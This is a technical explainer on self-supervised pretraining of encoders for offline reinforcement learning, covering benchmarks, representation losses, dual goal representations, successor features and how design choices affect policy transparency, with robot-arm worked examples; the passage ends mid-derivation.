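# Self-supervised pretraining for offline reinforcement learning and the transparency of the resulting policies

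## Offline reinforcement learning, self-supervised pretraining and policy transparency

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses a numerical signal of success to learn how to make a series of decisions. In the usual, online form, the program learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset of past behaviour. This suits settings where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) discusses medical treatment, dialogue systems and robotics as examples.

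Many recent methods add an earlier step, self-supervised pretraining, in which a neural network learns a compact description of the data using targets from the data itself, without a reward signal. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives data efficiency and generalisation as the main benefits of learned descriptions, and adds that sparse ones can make it easier to see which features drive an agent's decisions. That last benefit concerns policy transparency, the degree to which people can tell what a trained agent represents, which parts of that representation it uses, and why it chose an action.

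### A robot arm and its log

For example, a scripted controller might spend hours moving a robot arm at a table with a cube, a drawer, a window and two buttons that lock and unlock the drawer and the window. The arm opens, presses and lifts things at random, and the controller logs every step. The log does not record whether any movement was useful. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated datasets of this kind, called "play" data. An engineer who now wants the arm to put the cube in the drawer might add twenty episodes (complete runs of the task), labelled 1 when the cube is in the closed drawer and 0 at every other step.

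The state *s* is the situation at one time step: the joint angles, the position of the cube, how far the drawer is open, and whether it is locked. If the arm has only a camera, its input is an observation, from which it has to infer the state. The action *a* is the command to the motors, and it leads to the next state *s′*. The engineer's ones and zeros are the reward *r*. The play log is reward-free data because it has states and actions but no rewards. A policy, written π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

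Almost every step earns a reward of 0, so reward alone gives little guidance on what to do next. Value functions fill the gap. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards under a policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(*s*) = E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … | *s*₀ = *s* ]

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the arm earns its reward 100 steps later has a value of about 0.37, and a state 10 steps away has a value of about 0.90, so value rises as the arm gets closer to success. Q(*s*, *a*) is the same sum for a given first action, after which the policy takes over. For the best possible policy, Q obeys a recursion:

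Q(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ E[ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) ], with the maximum over all next actions *a′*

Q-learning trains a network until the two sides agree. The policy then takes whichever action has the highest Q.

### Why a fixed dataset causes trouble

The maximum in that recursion runs over all actions, including those the arm never tried in that state. Evaluating these untried actions means answering what Levine and colleagues describe as counterfactual queries, about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The network's estimates for them are extrapolations, with errors in both directions, but the maximum selects the overestimates. Suppose the logged actions at the closed drawer have values around 0.5, and the network assigns 0.8 to wrenching the drawer sideways, which nobody tried and which actually achieves nothing. The recursion copies that 0.8, slightly discounted, into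 the value of the preceding state and then the one before that, so the policy learns to move towards the state where it can wrench the drawer. An online learner would try the action, receive no reward and lower the estimate, but an offline learner can't make that correction because it can't try the action.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error and showed that it can be severe. They trained two copies of a standard algorithm side by side on a simulated hopping robot. Both learned from the same data, but only one controlled the robot to collect it. The other copy did much worse in every trial. When they gave the algorithm a million transitions from an expert, it soon began choosing non-expert actions whose values it overestimated. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

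A policy that only imitates the log will sooner or later make a small mistake, land in a state unlike any in the data, and make more mistakes there. Levine and colleagues cite a result showing that even if every logged action is optimal, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the episode's length. It grows only in proportion to the length if the learner can visit new states and get correct labels for them.

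One of the two common remedies in this literature is behaviour regularisation, which keeps the policy close to the logged actions. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) introduces the simplest version, TD3+BC. It modifies the online algorithm TD3 so that the policy maximises λQ(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)², where *a* is the logged action and λ sets the weight of value relative to imitation. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the penalty can also be used when training the value function.

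*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) trains a policy without computing the value of any action outside the dataset. The method fits V(*s*) to the Q-values of logged actions with an asymmetric squared error. At a setting of 0.9, this error weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so V settles near the value of the better logged actions. The method trains Q toward *r* + γV(*s′*), with no maximum over untried actions, and trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, with extra weight on those whose Q-values exceed V.

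### Pretraining first, policy second

Neither remedy does much about the engineer's other difficulty, which is that twenty labelled episodes are very few for learning both what matters on the table and what to do about it. The two-stage pipeline uses the hours of unlabelled play that otherwise go unused.

In the first stage, an encoder network φ learns to turn each state or image into a vector φ(*s*), its representation. The training targets come from the play log and don't involve rewards. For example, the encoder might be trained to help predict the next state from φ(*s*) and the action, or to help infer which action led from *s* to *s′*. In the second stage, an offline algorithm such as implicit Q-learning trains the policy and the value function on the labelled data, with φ(*s*) as their input in place of *s*. The engineer can freeze the encoder's weights after the first stage or fine-tune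 them during the second.

Whether the pretrained encoder is frozen or fine-tuned affects both the policy's performance and what engineers can learn about the policy. If the encoder is frozen, anything they learn about its representation after pretraining still holds after policy training. Fine-tuning can overwrite features that are irrelevant to the reward, so engineers have to repeat any earlier inspection.

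Self-supervision can also be added as an auxiliary loss, so that the encoder learns from both reward and self-supervised targets by minimising a weighted sum of the two errors. Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016), in *Loss is its own Reward*, tried both pretraining and joint training on Atari games. Under joint training, reward shapes the encoder from the first step, so there is never a reward-free representation that an engineer could inspect or reuse for a different task, such as opening a window instead of putting a cube in a drawer.

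Echchahed and Castro treat online or offline learning as one of several independent choices, alongside whether the encoder is pretrained or trained jointly, whether its training uses rewards, and whether it learns together with the policy or separately. For instance, an agent can use a pretrained encoder in online learning. Many online algorithms also reuse old recordings, which makes them "off-policy", but they keep collecting new ones, which can correct an inflated value estimate.

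The pipeline developed between 2016 and 2021 from two lines of work that were largely separate at first. Shelhamer and colleagues pretrained on transitions from a random policy, but their agents then learned online. The 2018 work on extrapolation error showed that off-policy algorithms could not simply be applied to a fixed dataset, and by 2020 offline learning had a tutorial and a common benchmark, D4RL. In *Representation Matters*, Yang and Nachum (2021) reported that research on representations had meanwhile stayed almost entirely online, and they extended it to static datasets, where they compared many pretraining objectives. Later that year, in *Understanding the World Through Action*, Levine (2021) argued for combining self-supervised objectives with offline learning as a general way to use unlabelled data. His example was a robot that "plays" only virtually, in its memories, and learns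 from old recordings how to bring about any outcome it can. He also noted that offline reinforcement learning has no good equivalent of the validation sets used to choose settings in supervised learning.

### OGBench and ExoRL

Two public collections of simulated tasks supply much of the evidence on these methods. Their scores mean different things.

Park and colleagues built OGBench for goal-conditioned policies, which take both the current state and a target state as input. The aim is to reach any state in the data from any other in as few steps as possible. Since the target itself defines success, the data need no reward labels. The collection has eight types of environment and 85 datasets:

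- mazes for a moving point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and a task in which the ant dribbles a ball
- a robot arm that stacks cubes, works the drawer and window described above, or solves a button puzzle with up to 2²⁴ configurations
- a drawing task with simulated powders, such as sand that piles up and fire that burns plants

Some of the datasets are deliberately limited. One kind of maze data contains only short trips, which the learner must join into long ones, and another contains little more than noisy wandering. Most tasks come in two versions, one with the exact state as input and one with small colour images.

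An OGBench score is the percentage of attempts that reach the target, averaged over five pairs of start and goal. In the original results with the exact state as input, the best of six reference algorithms scored 68 per cent with one cube, 40 per cent with two and 4 per cent with three, and all six scored 0 with four. With images as input, the best scores for one to four cubes were 89, 39, 21 and 14 per cent. Because the score is an average, a policy can score 40 per cent by reaching each goal in two out of five attempts, or by always reaching two of the goals and never the other three.

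OGBench also supports ordinary offline reinforcement learning with rewards. Its single-task variants each fix one goal and label every transition in the dataset with a reward for that goal, giving 410 tasks in total. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) runs all of its experiments on variants of this kind. Another variant replaces the full target state with a short code that holds only what the goal requires, such as the ant's position in the maze. This makes learning to represent goals much easier, so comparing results with those on the normal version can indicate how much of a method's difficulty comes from learning goal representations.

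*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) introduces ExoRL, a data-centred approach to offline reinforcement learning. The researchers ran nine exploration methods, one of them purely random, in simulated control environments. Each method collected transitions without any reward, usually a million of them. The researchers then computed a reward for every transition and trained offline algorithms on the labelled data. One dataset can therefore serve several tasks. For example, the same recordings of a two-legged walker can be used to train policies for standing, walking, running and flipping.

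An ExoRL score is a return, the total reward in an episode, averaged over ten episodes and ten training runs. Each of a walker episode's 1000 steps earns between 0 and 1, so the return on every walker task lies between 0 and 1000. The tasks still differ in difficulty. Using a single dataset, the algorithms nearly solved standing and walking but were further from the best possible performance at running.

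Scores on ExoRL also depend heavily on which agent collected the data. Plain TD3, which has no protection against extrapolation error, usually beat TD3+BC and two other offline algorithms on the exploratory datasets. On data from an agent trained for one task, TD3+BC did best on that task. This fits the account of overestimation above. When the data cover most actions, there are few untried actions to overvalue, and a penalty that keeps the policy close to aimless exploration hurts performance. A gain from pretraining on one kind of dataset may therefore not carry over to another.

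Averages also hide variation between episodes. Fujimoto and Gu found that every offline algorithm they tested, including their own, produced policies whose worst episode could score far below the mean. The same kind of policy did not typically do this after online training. Someone relying on the arm would want to know when it will fail, and no score on either benchmark shows that.

### Three questions about transparency

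"Do we understand this policy?" is too vague to test. It splits into three questions, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence:

1. What does the representation encode? A common test is a linear probe, a simple linear model that tries to read some quantity, such as the position of the cube, from the frozen representation. Shelhamer and colleagues did an early version of this with fixed policy networks.
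2. What does the policy use? Here one has to change part of the representation and see whether the action changes.
3. Can a person predict or explain an action? Only a study with people can settle this.

The robot arm example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the encoder gives two numbers: *z*₁ is 1 when the gripper holds the drawer handle, and *z*₂ is 1 when the drawer is locked. The encoder represents the lock because the first stage trained it to support predictions of the next state, and a locked drawer does not open. But the drawer was unlocked in all twenty labelled episodes, and the policy learned to pull with a strength of 1 × *z*₁ + 0 × *z*₂.

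A probe recovers the state of the lock perfectly, but changing *z*₂ from 0 to 1 has no effect on the pull, so the policy does not use *z*₂. An engineer who has seen only the probe result may well expect the arm to press the unlock button first, but it pulls on the locked drawer instead. A benchmark would not reveal the fault if the drawer started unlocked in every test episode.

Now suppose training had instead produced the numbers (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2, and the policy gave each a weight of 1/√2. The weighted sum is still *z*₁, so the arm behaves as before and the lock still has no effect on the action. A linear probe still recovers the lock. But each number now mixes the grip with the lock, and the policy weights both numbers equally, so a person who inspects them one at a time could easily conclude that the lock affects the action.

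The third question can also have a good answer when the first two have none. Someone who has watched the arm for an afternoon may correctly predict that it will pull the handle without knowing anything about the encoder. If that person says the arm pulls because it has checked the lock, the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, so a study of people has to measure predictions and explanations separately.

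## How encoders are pretrained before offline reinforcement learning

The encoder in the locked-drawer example kept the state of the lock because its training target, the next state, depended on whether the drawer was locked. With a different target, the encoder could have dropped this information before the engineer added any rewards. A probe could not then have found it in the representation, nor could a policy built on that representation have used it. Because the training loss sets these limits, it matters what information each common loss pushes an encoder to keep and what it lets the encoder drop.

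### Reconstruction and next-state prediction

An autoencoder learns a representation from which a second network, the decoder D, can rebuild the input. Training minimises the reconstruction error

L = E[ ‖D(φ(*o*)) − *o*‖² ]

where *o* is the camera image and the double bars stand for the size of the difference, here summed over all pixels. The code φ(*o*) holds far fewer numbers than the image, so the encoder has to leave something out, and the loss settles what by counting pixels. Suppose a small lamp shows whether the drawer is locked, and the lamp covers 9 pixels of a 64 × 64 image. That is 0.2 per cent of the picture. Getting the lamp completely wrong may cost less than getting the shade of the table slightly wrong. Echchahed and Castro describe this as a common failure: when the relevant features fill a small part of a noisy image, the encoder may preserve needless detail instead.

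Variational autoencoders add a penalty that pulls the codes towards a fixed distribution, usually a Gaussian. The β-VAE variant strengthens this penalty to try to put separate factors, such as the colour of the cube and the position of the arm, in separate parts of the code.

Next-state prediction replaces the target with what happens next:

L = E[ ‖D(φ(*s*), *a*) − *s′*‖² ]

The lock now matters more, since when the arm pulls, a locked drawer stays shut and an unlocked one slides out, which changes hundreds of pixels. The loss still gives the lock little weight overall, because the arm pulls the drawer in only a few of the logged steps. The encoder can discard random flicker in the image, because the best prediction of pure noise is its average and storing the flicker wouldn't improve the prediction. But it has to keep irrelevant detail that persists from one frame to the next, such as the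 wallpaper pattern.

An inverse dynamics model instead predicts the action from φ(*s*) and φ(*s′*). This favours features that the agent controls. The encoder can discard the wallpaper or a shadow drifting across the table, because neither reveals which command the motors received. But the change in the arm's joint angles may be enough to identify the command, in which case the loss does not require the encoder to represent even the position of the cube.

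### Masked prediction, with SPIN as a worked example

Masked prediction hides part of the input and trains a network to restore it. The language model BERT learned this way from sentences with missing words. In reinforcement learning, the hidden part can be a state, an action or a stretch of a recording. Landers, Killian and colleagues (2026) hide parts of single actions in Structured Policy Initialization (SPIN), a two-stage pipeline presented in *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces*.

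SPIN is for agents that choose many settings at once. A simulated dog with 38 joints and 30 possible settings per joint has 30³⁸ possible actions, about 10⁵⁶, and no algorithm can check them all for the highest Q-value. A common shortcut is to learn a separate policy for each joint, but choosing each joint's setting independently often produces incoherent movements.

The first stage trains a transformer, a type of network in which each element of the input can draw on all the others. Its input is several vectors for the state and one for each sub-action, meaning the setting of one joint. For every logged pair of state and action, the procedure picks a random set of sub-actions. It replaces each one with a mask marker 80 per cent of the time and with a random setting 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Because some of the visible settings are wrong, the transformer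 cannot simply copy its input.

The transformer turns the altered action into one vector *h*ᵢ per joint, and a small output network, or head, converts *h*ᵢ into a probability for each possible setting. The loss is the cross-entropy

L = E[ Σᵢ −log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) ]

where *a*ᵢ is the setting in the log and the sum covers only the picked joints. A joint adds 0.69 to the loss if its true setting gets a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gets 0.9. If a walking robot in the log always bends its knee when its hip swings forward, the transformer can lower the loss by inferring a masked knee from the hip.

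This loss includes neither the next state nor a reward. It trains the transformer to encode which settings occur together in which states, but not what those settings achieve. The transformer therefore keeps a feature of the state only if the logged actions depend on it. For example, if the controller in a play log pulled locked and unlocked drawers equally often, a transformer trained on that log could ignore the lock.

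In the second stage, SPIN freezes the transformer. There is no action to feed in, because choosing one is now the policy's job, so trainable vectors called queries take the place of the sub-actions. The transformer combines the queries with the state and returns a vector *z*ᵢ for each joint. New heads turn these vectors into probabilities, and the policy is their product:

π(*a* | *s*) = Πᵢ π(*a*ᵢ | *s*, *z*ᵢ)

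Implicit Q-learning then trains the policy by its usual weighted imitation of the logged actions, with *w*(*s*, *a*) as the weight:

maximise E[ *w*(*s*, *a*) Σᵢ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*, *z*ᵢ) ]

Training updates only the queries and heads within the policy. A separate value network trains alongside them and supplies the weights for weighted imitation. Other algorithms can replace implicit Q-learning if they also train the policy by weighted imitation. Conservative Q-learning is unsuitable because it adjusts values across the whole action space, which would require a sum over all 10⁵⁶ actions.

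Shared attention preserves the dependencies between joints, as Landers and colleagues write, but only in a limited sense. The queries are the same in every state once training ends, so each *z*ᵢ depends only on the state, and the policy draws each joint's setting independently given that state. The transformer can coordinate how the probabilities change from one state to the next. But if the log contains two equally good gaits for the same state, the policy can still take the front legs from one and the hind legs from the other.

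The researchers also trained the same transformer with two other objectives. One trained it to compress each action into a random code and decode it, like a variational autoencoder. The other, a contrastive objective, trained it to match each joint's vector to the average of the rest. Masking gave the highest return on three of four tasks, but by margins no larger than the spread between training runs. Its clearer advantage was faster pretraining.

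### Contrastive learning of which states follow which

Contrastive learning replaces prediction with a matching test. Given a state *s*, the encoder has to pick out a state *s*₊ that came later in the same recording from a set of decoys drawn at random from the dataset. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

L = −E[ log ( exp(ψ(*s*)·φ(*s*₊)) / Σⱼ exp(ψ(*s*)·φ(*s*ⱼ)) ) ]

where ψ and φ are two encoders, the dot denotes the inner product of their outputs, and the sum runs over the true future and all the decoys. With three decoys and equal scores, the true future gets a probability of 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If its score is 3 points higher than each decoy's, the probability rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14.

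*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) gives the score at the optimum as the logarithm, up to a constant, of the ratio between how often *s*₊ follows *s* and how common *s*₊ is in the data overall. The encoder therefore keeps whatever helps to connect a state with its own future. This includes the lock, which usually stays the same for many steps, but also the light in the room if it differs between recordings. The encoder can lose details that change too fast to connect one moment with a later one.

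The choice of decoys also affects what the encoder learns. Echchahed and Castro note that the encoder soon stops learning from easy decoys, and that very hard ones can hinder learning. They also note that the method needs large batches to supply enough decoys.

With offline data, the loss also misses routes that combine separate recordings. Suppose one recording leads from the edge of the table to the drawer and another from the drawer to the window. No training pair joins the edge to the window, although an agent could make the trip by combining the two recordings. Lawson and colleagues find that when several policies produced the data, the loss approximates an average of where each policy went on its own. A temporal-difference loss, which learns from single transitions and passes its estimates backwards as Q-learning does, approximates where the combined policy can go.

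### Latent prediction and the problem of collapse

Latent prediction keeps the idea of predicting the future but drops the decoder. A predictor T takes the current code and the action, and its target is the code of the next state:

L = E[ ‖T(φ(*s*), *a*) − φ(*s′*)‖² ]

This objective doesn't require reconstructing an image, so the encoder can discard details such as wallpaper and flicker, but it can also discard everything else. If the encoder φ maps every state to the same constant vector and the predictor T returns that vector, the loss is exactly zero and the representation is useless. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes preventing this failure, called collapse, as one of the central challenges for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the family these methods belong to. Collapse can also be partial, with codes that vary along only a few of their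 dimensions.

The standard remedy is the stop-gradient. During each update, the optimiser treats φ(*s′*) as a fixed number, so the encoder learns only through the prediction. In a one-dimensional example, the state is a number that shrinks by 10 per cent per step, the encoder multiplies it by *w*, and the predictor multiplies the code by 0.5 when the correct factor is 0.9. The error is (0.5*ws* − 0.9*ws*)², or 0.16*w*²*s*². Without a stop-gradient, the optimiser can reduce the error by shrinking *w*, which drives the code towards zero. With a stop-gradient, the target 0.9*ws* is fixed and the prediction 0.5*ws* is too small, so the optimiser increases *w*. A constant code would still have zero loss, but the optimiser no longer steadily moves the encoder towards it.

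Many methods also take the target from a second copy of the encoder, called the target network, whose weights are a moving average of the original's. If the copy's weights move 0.5 per cent of the way toward the original's at each update, the targets change slowly and training is more stable. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes Self-Predictive Representations, a widely used method of this kind that predicts five steps ahead and was developed for online learning.

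These two devices work well in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that theory only partly explains them, since a method that uses them does not in general minimise any well-defined loss. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised version with linear predictors and suitable starting weights does not collapse.

Another group of remedies adds a term that makes collapse expensive. Bagatella and colleagues combine the stop-gradient and target networks with a penalty on codes of different states that point in similar directions:

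L = ½ E[ (φ(*s*)·φ(*u*))² ] − E[ ‖φ(*s*)‖² ]

Here *s* and *u* are two states drawn separately from the data. A constant code can reach a value no lower than −0.5, while a code that spreads evenly over 50 dimensions can reach −25.

Maes and colleagues use neither the stop-gradient nor the target network. Their regulariser projects the codes onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a Gaussian distribution along each one. A constant code incurs a high penalty because all its mass is on a single point. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) criticises the regulariser for ensuring variety without favouring any particular kind of variation. On real outdoor images, the code may therefore describe incidental detail rather than physical structure.

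Other remedies for collapse are more selective. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) examines adding an inverse dynamics loss, so that the codes must retain what distinguishes the effects of different actions. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) uses both this loss and the Gaussian regulariser. *VPFlow* (2026) instead trains its predicted codes to support estimates of how far away a goal is. An empty representation would satisfy the prediction loss alone, so what the encoder keeps depends heavily on the remedy for collapse, and "latent prediction" is an incomplete description of a method.

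How far ahead the encoder predicts also matters, because one-step prediction captures only what happens within a step. Lawson and colleagues predict the code of a state *k* steps ahead, where *k* is random and averages 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. They use this as an auxiliary loss while training a policy to imitate the data, not as a separate first stage. TD-JEPA predicts the long-run future under many policies, which connects latent prediction to the theory of successor features.

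### Temporal distances and dual goal representations

A goal-conditioned policy needs a representation of its goal, and the raw image of the goal contains much that has nothing to do with reaching it. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by how far away it is from everywhere else. Formally, the dual representation of a goal *g* is a function that takes any state *s* and returns the temporal distance from *s* to *g*:

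φ*(*g*) = ( *s* ↦ *d*(*s*, *g*) )

The distance from state *s* to goal *g* is *d*(*s*, *g*) = log_γ V(*s*, *g*), where γ is the discount factor and V is the best achievable value when the agent receives a single reward of 1 on reaching the goal. If actions have deterministic outcomes, this distance equals the number of steps on the shortest path.

Take a simple drawer that locks whenever it closes, with a button that locks and unlocks it. It has three states, so each goal's representation is a list of three distances:

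| Goal | From locked | From unlocked | From open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlocked | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Open | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An agent at the locked drawer whose goal is (2, 1, 0) can work out what to do without seeing a picture of an open drawer. Pulling leaves the drawer in the locked state, at distance 2, while pressing the button moves it to the unlocked state, at distance 1, so the agent should press the button.

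The sufficiency theorem generalises this reasoning. In any environment with discrete states and actions, some policy achieves the best possible value for every pair of state and goal using only the current state and the dual representation of the goal. The policy constructed in the proof takes the action in state *s* that maximises the expected value of γ raised to the distance from the next state to the goal. That quantity is V(*s′*, *g*), so this action also has the highest Q. The authors restrict the theorem to discrete spaces for simplicity and expect it to extend to continuous ones. The theorem guarantees that the representation contains enough information, but the policy in the proof also depends on where each action leads, and the theorem does not guarantee that a network will learn this from data.

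The noise-invariance theorem applies to goals given as noisy observations. It assumes that each observation depends only on the environment's current hidden state, that no observation could come from two different hidden states, and that the goal counts as reached whenever the current hidden state matches the goal's. Under these assumptions, two observations of the same hidden state have the same dual representation, because replacing one with the other as the goal doesn't change any rewards, and therefore doesn't change any values or distances.

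Each assumption can fail in the robot arm example. If the camera cannot see whether the drawer is locked, the locked and unlocked hidden states can produce the same image. A slowly moving shadow carries over from one step to the next, so it has to count as part of the hidden state, and two images with different shadows become different goals.

In practice, the exact representation is out of reach, because the state space is too large to list and nobody knows the true distances. Park and colleagues approximate it with an inner product. They train a state encoder ψ and a goal encoder φ so that ψ(*s*)·φ(*g*) estimates the value of *s* for the goal *g*, and then use the vector φ(*g*), usually 256 numbers long, as the goal's representation. Training uses a goal-conditioned form of implicit Q-learning with two losses. The first is the squared error

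( Q(*s*, *a*, *g*) − *r*(*s*, *g*) − γψ(*s′*)·φ(*g*) )²

and the second is implicit Q-learning's asymmetric error, with ψ(*s*)·φ(*g*) in place of V(*s*).

The procedure relabels each logged transition with a goal, which is the current state in 20 per cent of cases, a later state from the same recording in 50 per cent, and a random state from the dataset in 30 per cent. The reward is 0 if the state is the goal and −1 otherwise. The targets therefore come from the data, as in self-supervision, but the encoder learns them by estimating values, as an offline reinforcement learning algorithm does. Errors in those estimates can carry over into the encoder.

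The learned vector only approximates what the theorems describe, for several reasons:

- An inner product can match any function of two inputs to any accuracy, but only if the vectors are long enough, and 256 numbers may not be.
- The values come from a limited dataset. If the log contains no good route to a goal, the estimated distance will be too long.
- With rewards of −1, the value for a goal *d* steps away is −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, goals 500 and 600 steps away have values of −99.3 and −99.8, a gap that estimation errors can easily swamp.
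- The noise theorem counts a goal as reached when the hidden state matches, but the practical reward requires the recorded observation itself to match. Two noisy images of the same scene count as different goals, and any invariance has to come from the way the network generalises.

One of the researchers' tests suggests that the learned inner product does not hold everything a policy needs. Policies extracted directly from it usually did worse than those trained with a second value function on top. Their explanation is that the four-legged ant's position is enough to describe a goal in a maze, but controlling the ant requires all its joint angles.

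Several earlier methods used the straight-line distance between two codes, ‖φ(*s*) − φ(*g*)‖, in place of the inner product. That distance is the same in both directions, but temporal distance is not. In the table, going from open to locked takes one step and going back takes two.

### Design choices that affect transparency

Even when methods use the same loss, what an engineer can inspect depends partly on whether the encoder handles states, goals or actions. SPIN's transformer represents combinations of joint settings in a given state, so studying it can show how the joints work together. A dual goal policy uses φ only for the goal and receives the current state separately. A probe of φ(*g*) might recover a drawer's position in the goal, but it can't show how the policy represents the drawer in the current state. Bagatella and colleagues train separate encoders for states and tasks. In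 their example, a robot's control depends on its joint positions and velocities, while its tasks may depend on the layout of the rooms in a building.

Encoding the goal separately gives engineers a vector to study, but it can hurt performance. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy stacks the current image and the goal image and processes them together. Park and colleagues found that every method with a separate goal encoder, including their own, failed completely on the image version of the button puzzle. An ordinary policy also failed once they made it process the two images separately.

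Freezing the encoder keeps earlier findings about it valid, but the resulting loss in performance varies. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports a large loss for DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on general images, on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Success averaged 97.0 per cent with fine-tuning and 77.2 per cent with a frozen encoder, slightly less than the 78.1 per cent from an encoder with no pretraining. A probe for detail relevant to actions explained 81 per cent of the variance after fine-tuning and 24 per cent without it. Fine-tuning can therefore add readable information as well as overwrite it. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), cutting the encoder's learning rate to a tenth of the action network's also lowered a robot policy's success, from 56–59 per cent to 41–43 per cent.

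Neither experiment used offline reinforcement learning on top of an encoder pretrained on the same data. SPIN did, and freezing its transformer gave better average returns than learning everything jointly, plausibly because its pretraining data came from the same robot and tasks, whereas DINOv2 had to transfer from general images. An engineer who wants a frozen encoder to inspect has good reason to pretrain it on data close to the final task.

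Some methods fall between freezing the encoder and training it jointly with the policy. The dual goal method can train its encoder φ and its policy at the same time, but it blocks the policy's gradients from passing through φ. In the image tasks, though, the visual networks that supply the system's input also learn from the policy's losses. Among methods for unseen rewards, successor-feature methods need a trained encoder before they can train a policy, while forward-backward methods learn the two together, as Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) explain in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*. With joint learning, an engineer can't examine a finished representation until the policy is trained too.

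The last choice is whether to train a decoder, which turns the code back into an observation. An autoencoder includes one, so an engineer can change one number in the code and see how the picture changes. Contrastive learning and latent prediction don't. The engineer can train a decoder afterwards on the frozen codes, but its images depend on the decoder as well as the code. If the code has lost the lock's state, a simple decoder will draw a blurred lamp, and a powerful one may draw a sharp lamp of the wrong colour. Neither image shows whether the policy uses the lamp.

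An engineer can read a dual goal code differently, by taking the inner product of φ(*g*) with ψ(*s*) for many states in a maze. This gives a map of how far each point is from the goal, which the engineer can check against the walls. The individual numbers in the code remain hard to interpret. Rotating all the vectors φ(*g*) and ψ(*s*) in the same way leaves every inner product unchanged, so the loss doesn't favor codes in which a single number represents the lock. Rotation also leaves unchanged the contrastive loss above and the two penalties that spread out the codes in latent prediction. An engineer who reads such a code one number at a time may therefore find the grip and the lock mixed together, as in the rotated version of the robot arm's code.

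## Theory of representations meant to serve every reward

Whichever loss trains the encoder, the engineer still has to train a policy for each task. If a robot has learned to put a cube in a drawer and now has to open a window, the engineer can reuse the encoder but must train a second value function and a second policy. Zero-shot reinforcement learning moves policy training into pretraining too. It trains a family of policies on reward-free data, and once the engineer specifies a reward, a short calculation selects one of them. The representation therefore has to contain enough information about the future to compare actions under any reward.

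### Separating dynamics from reward

The Q-value of an action depends on where the policy goes afterwards and on how much reward it finds there. The successor measure describes only where the policy goes. For each state *s*⁺, it gives the expected number of future visits, with later visits counting for less:

M(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*) = Pr(*s*₁ = *s*⁺) + γ Pr(*s*₂ = *s*⁺) + γ² Pr(*s*₃ = *s*⁺) + …

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the states the agent reaches by taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy.

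Suppose an arm can only be in three states: holding the handle of a closed drawer, holding the handle of an open drawer, or standing free beside an open drawer. Its policy pulls, lets go and then stays put. With γ = 0.9, pulling the closed drawer leads to one visit to "holding, open" and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to "free, open". The Q-value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these visits:

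Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ M(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*) *r*(*s*⁺)

If an open drawer earns 1 per step, pulling is worth 1 + 9 = 10. If holding the handle earns 1 per step, pulling is worth 1. Both sums use the same visits with different rewards.

A network can learn the successor measure from a play log because the measure's definition does not include reward. The measure obeys a recursion like the one for Q, in which the visits from *s* equal the visit to the next state plus γ times the visits from that state. However, a table of visits between all pairs of states is far too large for anything but toy problems. Each policy also has its own table, and a new reward usually requires a new policy.

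### Successor features and the task vector

Successor features shrink the table by giving each state a short code ψ(*s*). Assume for now that the reward is a linear function of the code, *r*(*s*) = ψ(*s*)·*z*. Then *z* can move outside the sum:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ M(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*) ψ(*s*⁺)·*z* = F(*s*, *a*)·*z*

The vector F(*s*, *a*) holds the successor features, the discounted sum of the codes the policy will visit. The task vector *z* holds everything specific to the reward.

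In the drawer example, let the first number of the code be 1 when the arm holds the handle, and the second be 1 when the drawer is open. "Holding, closed" has the code (1, 0), "free, open" has (0, 1) and "holding, open" has (1, 1). After pulling, the successor features are 1 × (1, 1) + 9 × (0, 1) = (1, 10). If the arm waits one step before it pulls, they are (1.9, 9). A reward for an open drawer has the task vector (0, 1), so pulling is worth 10 and waiting 9.

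Nobody has to guess the task vector. Given some states with reward labels, least squares finds the *z* that makes ψ(*s*)·*z* match the labels as closely as possible:

*z* = ( Σ ψ(*s*)ψ(*s*)ᵀ )⁻¹ Σ ψ(*s*)*r*(*s*)

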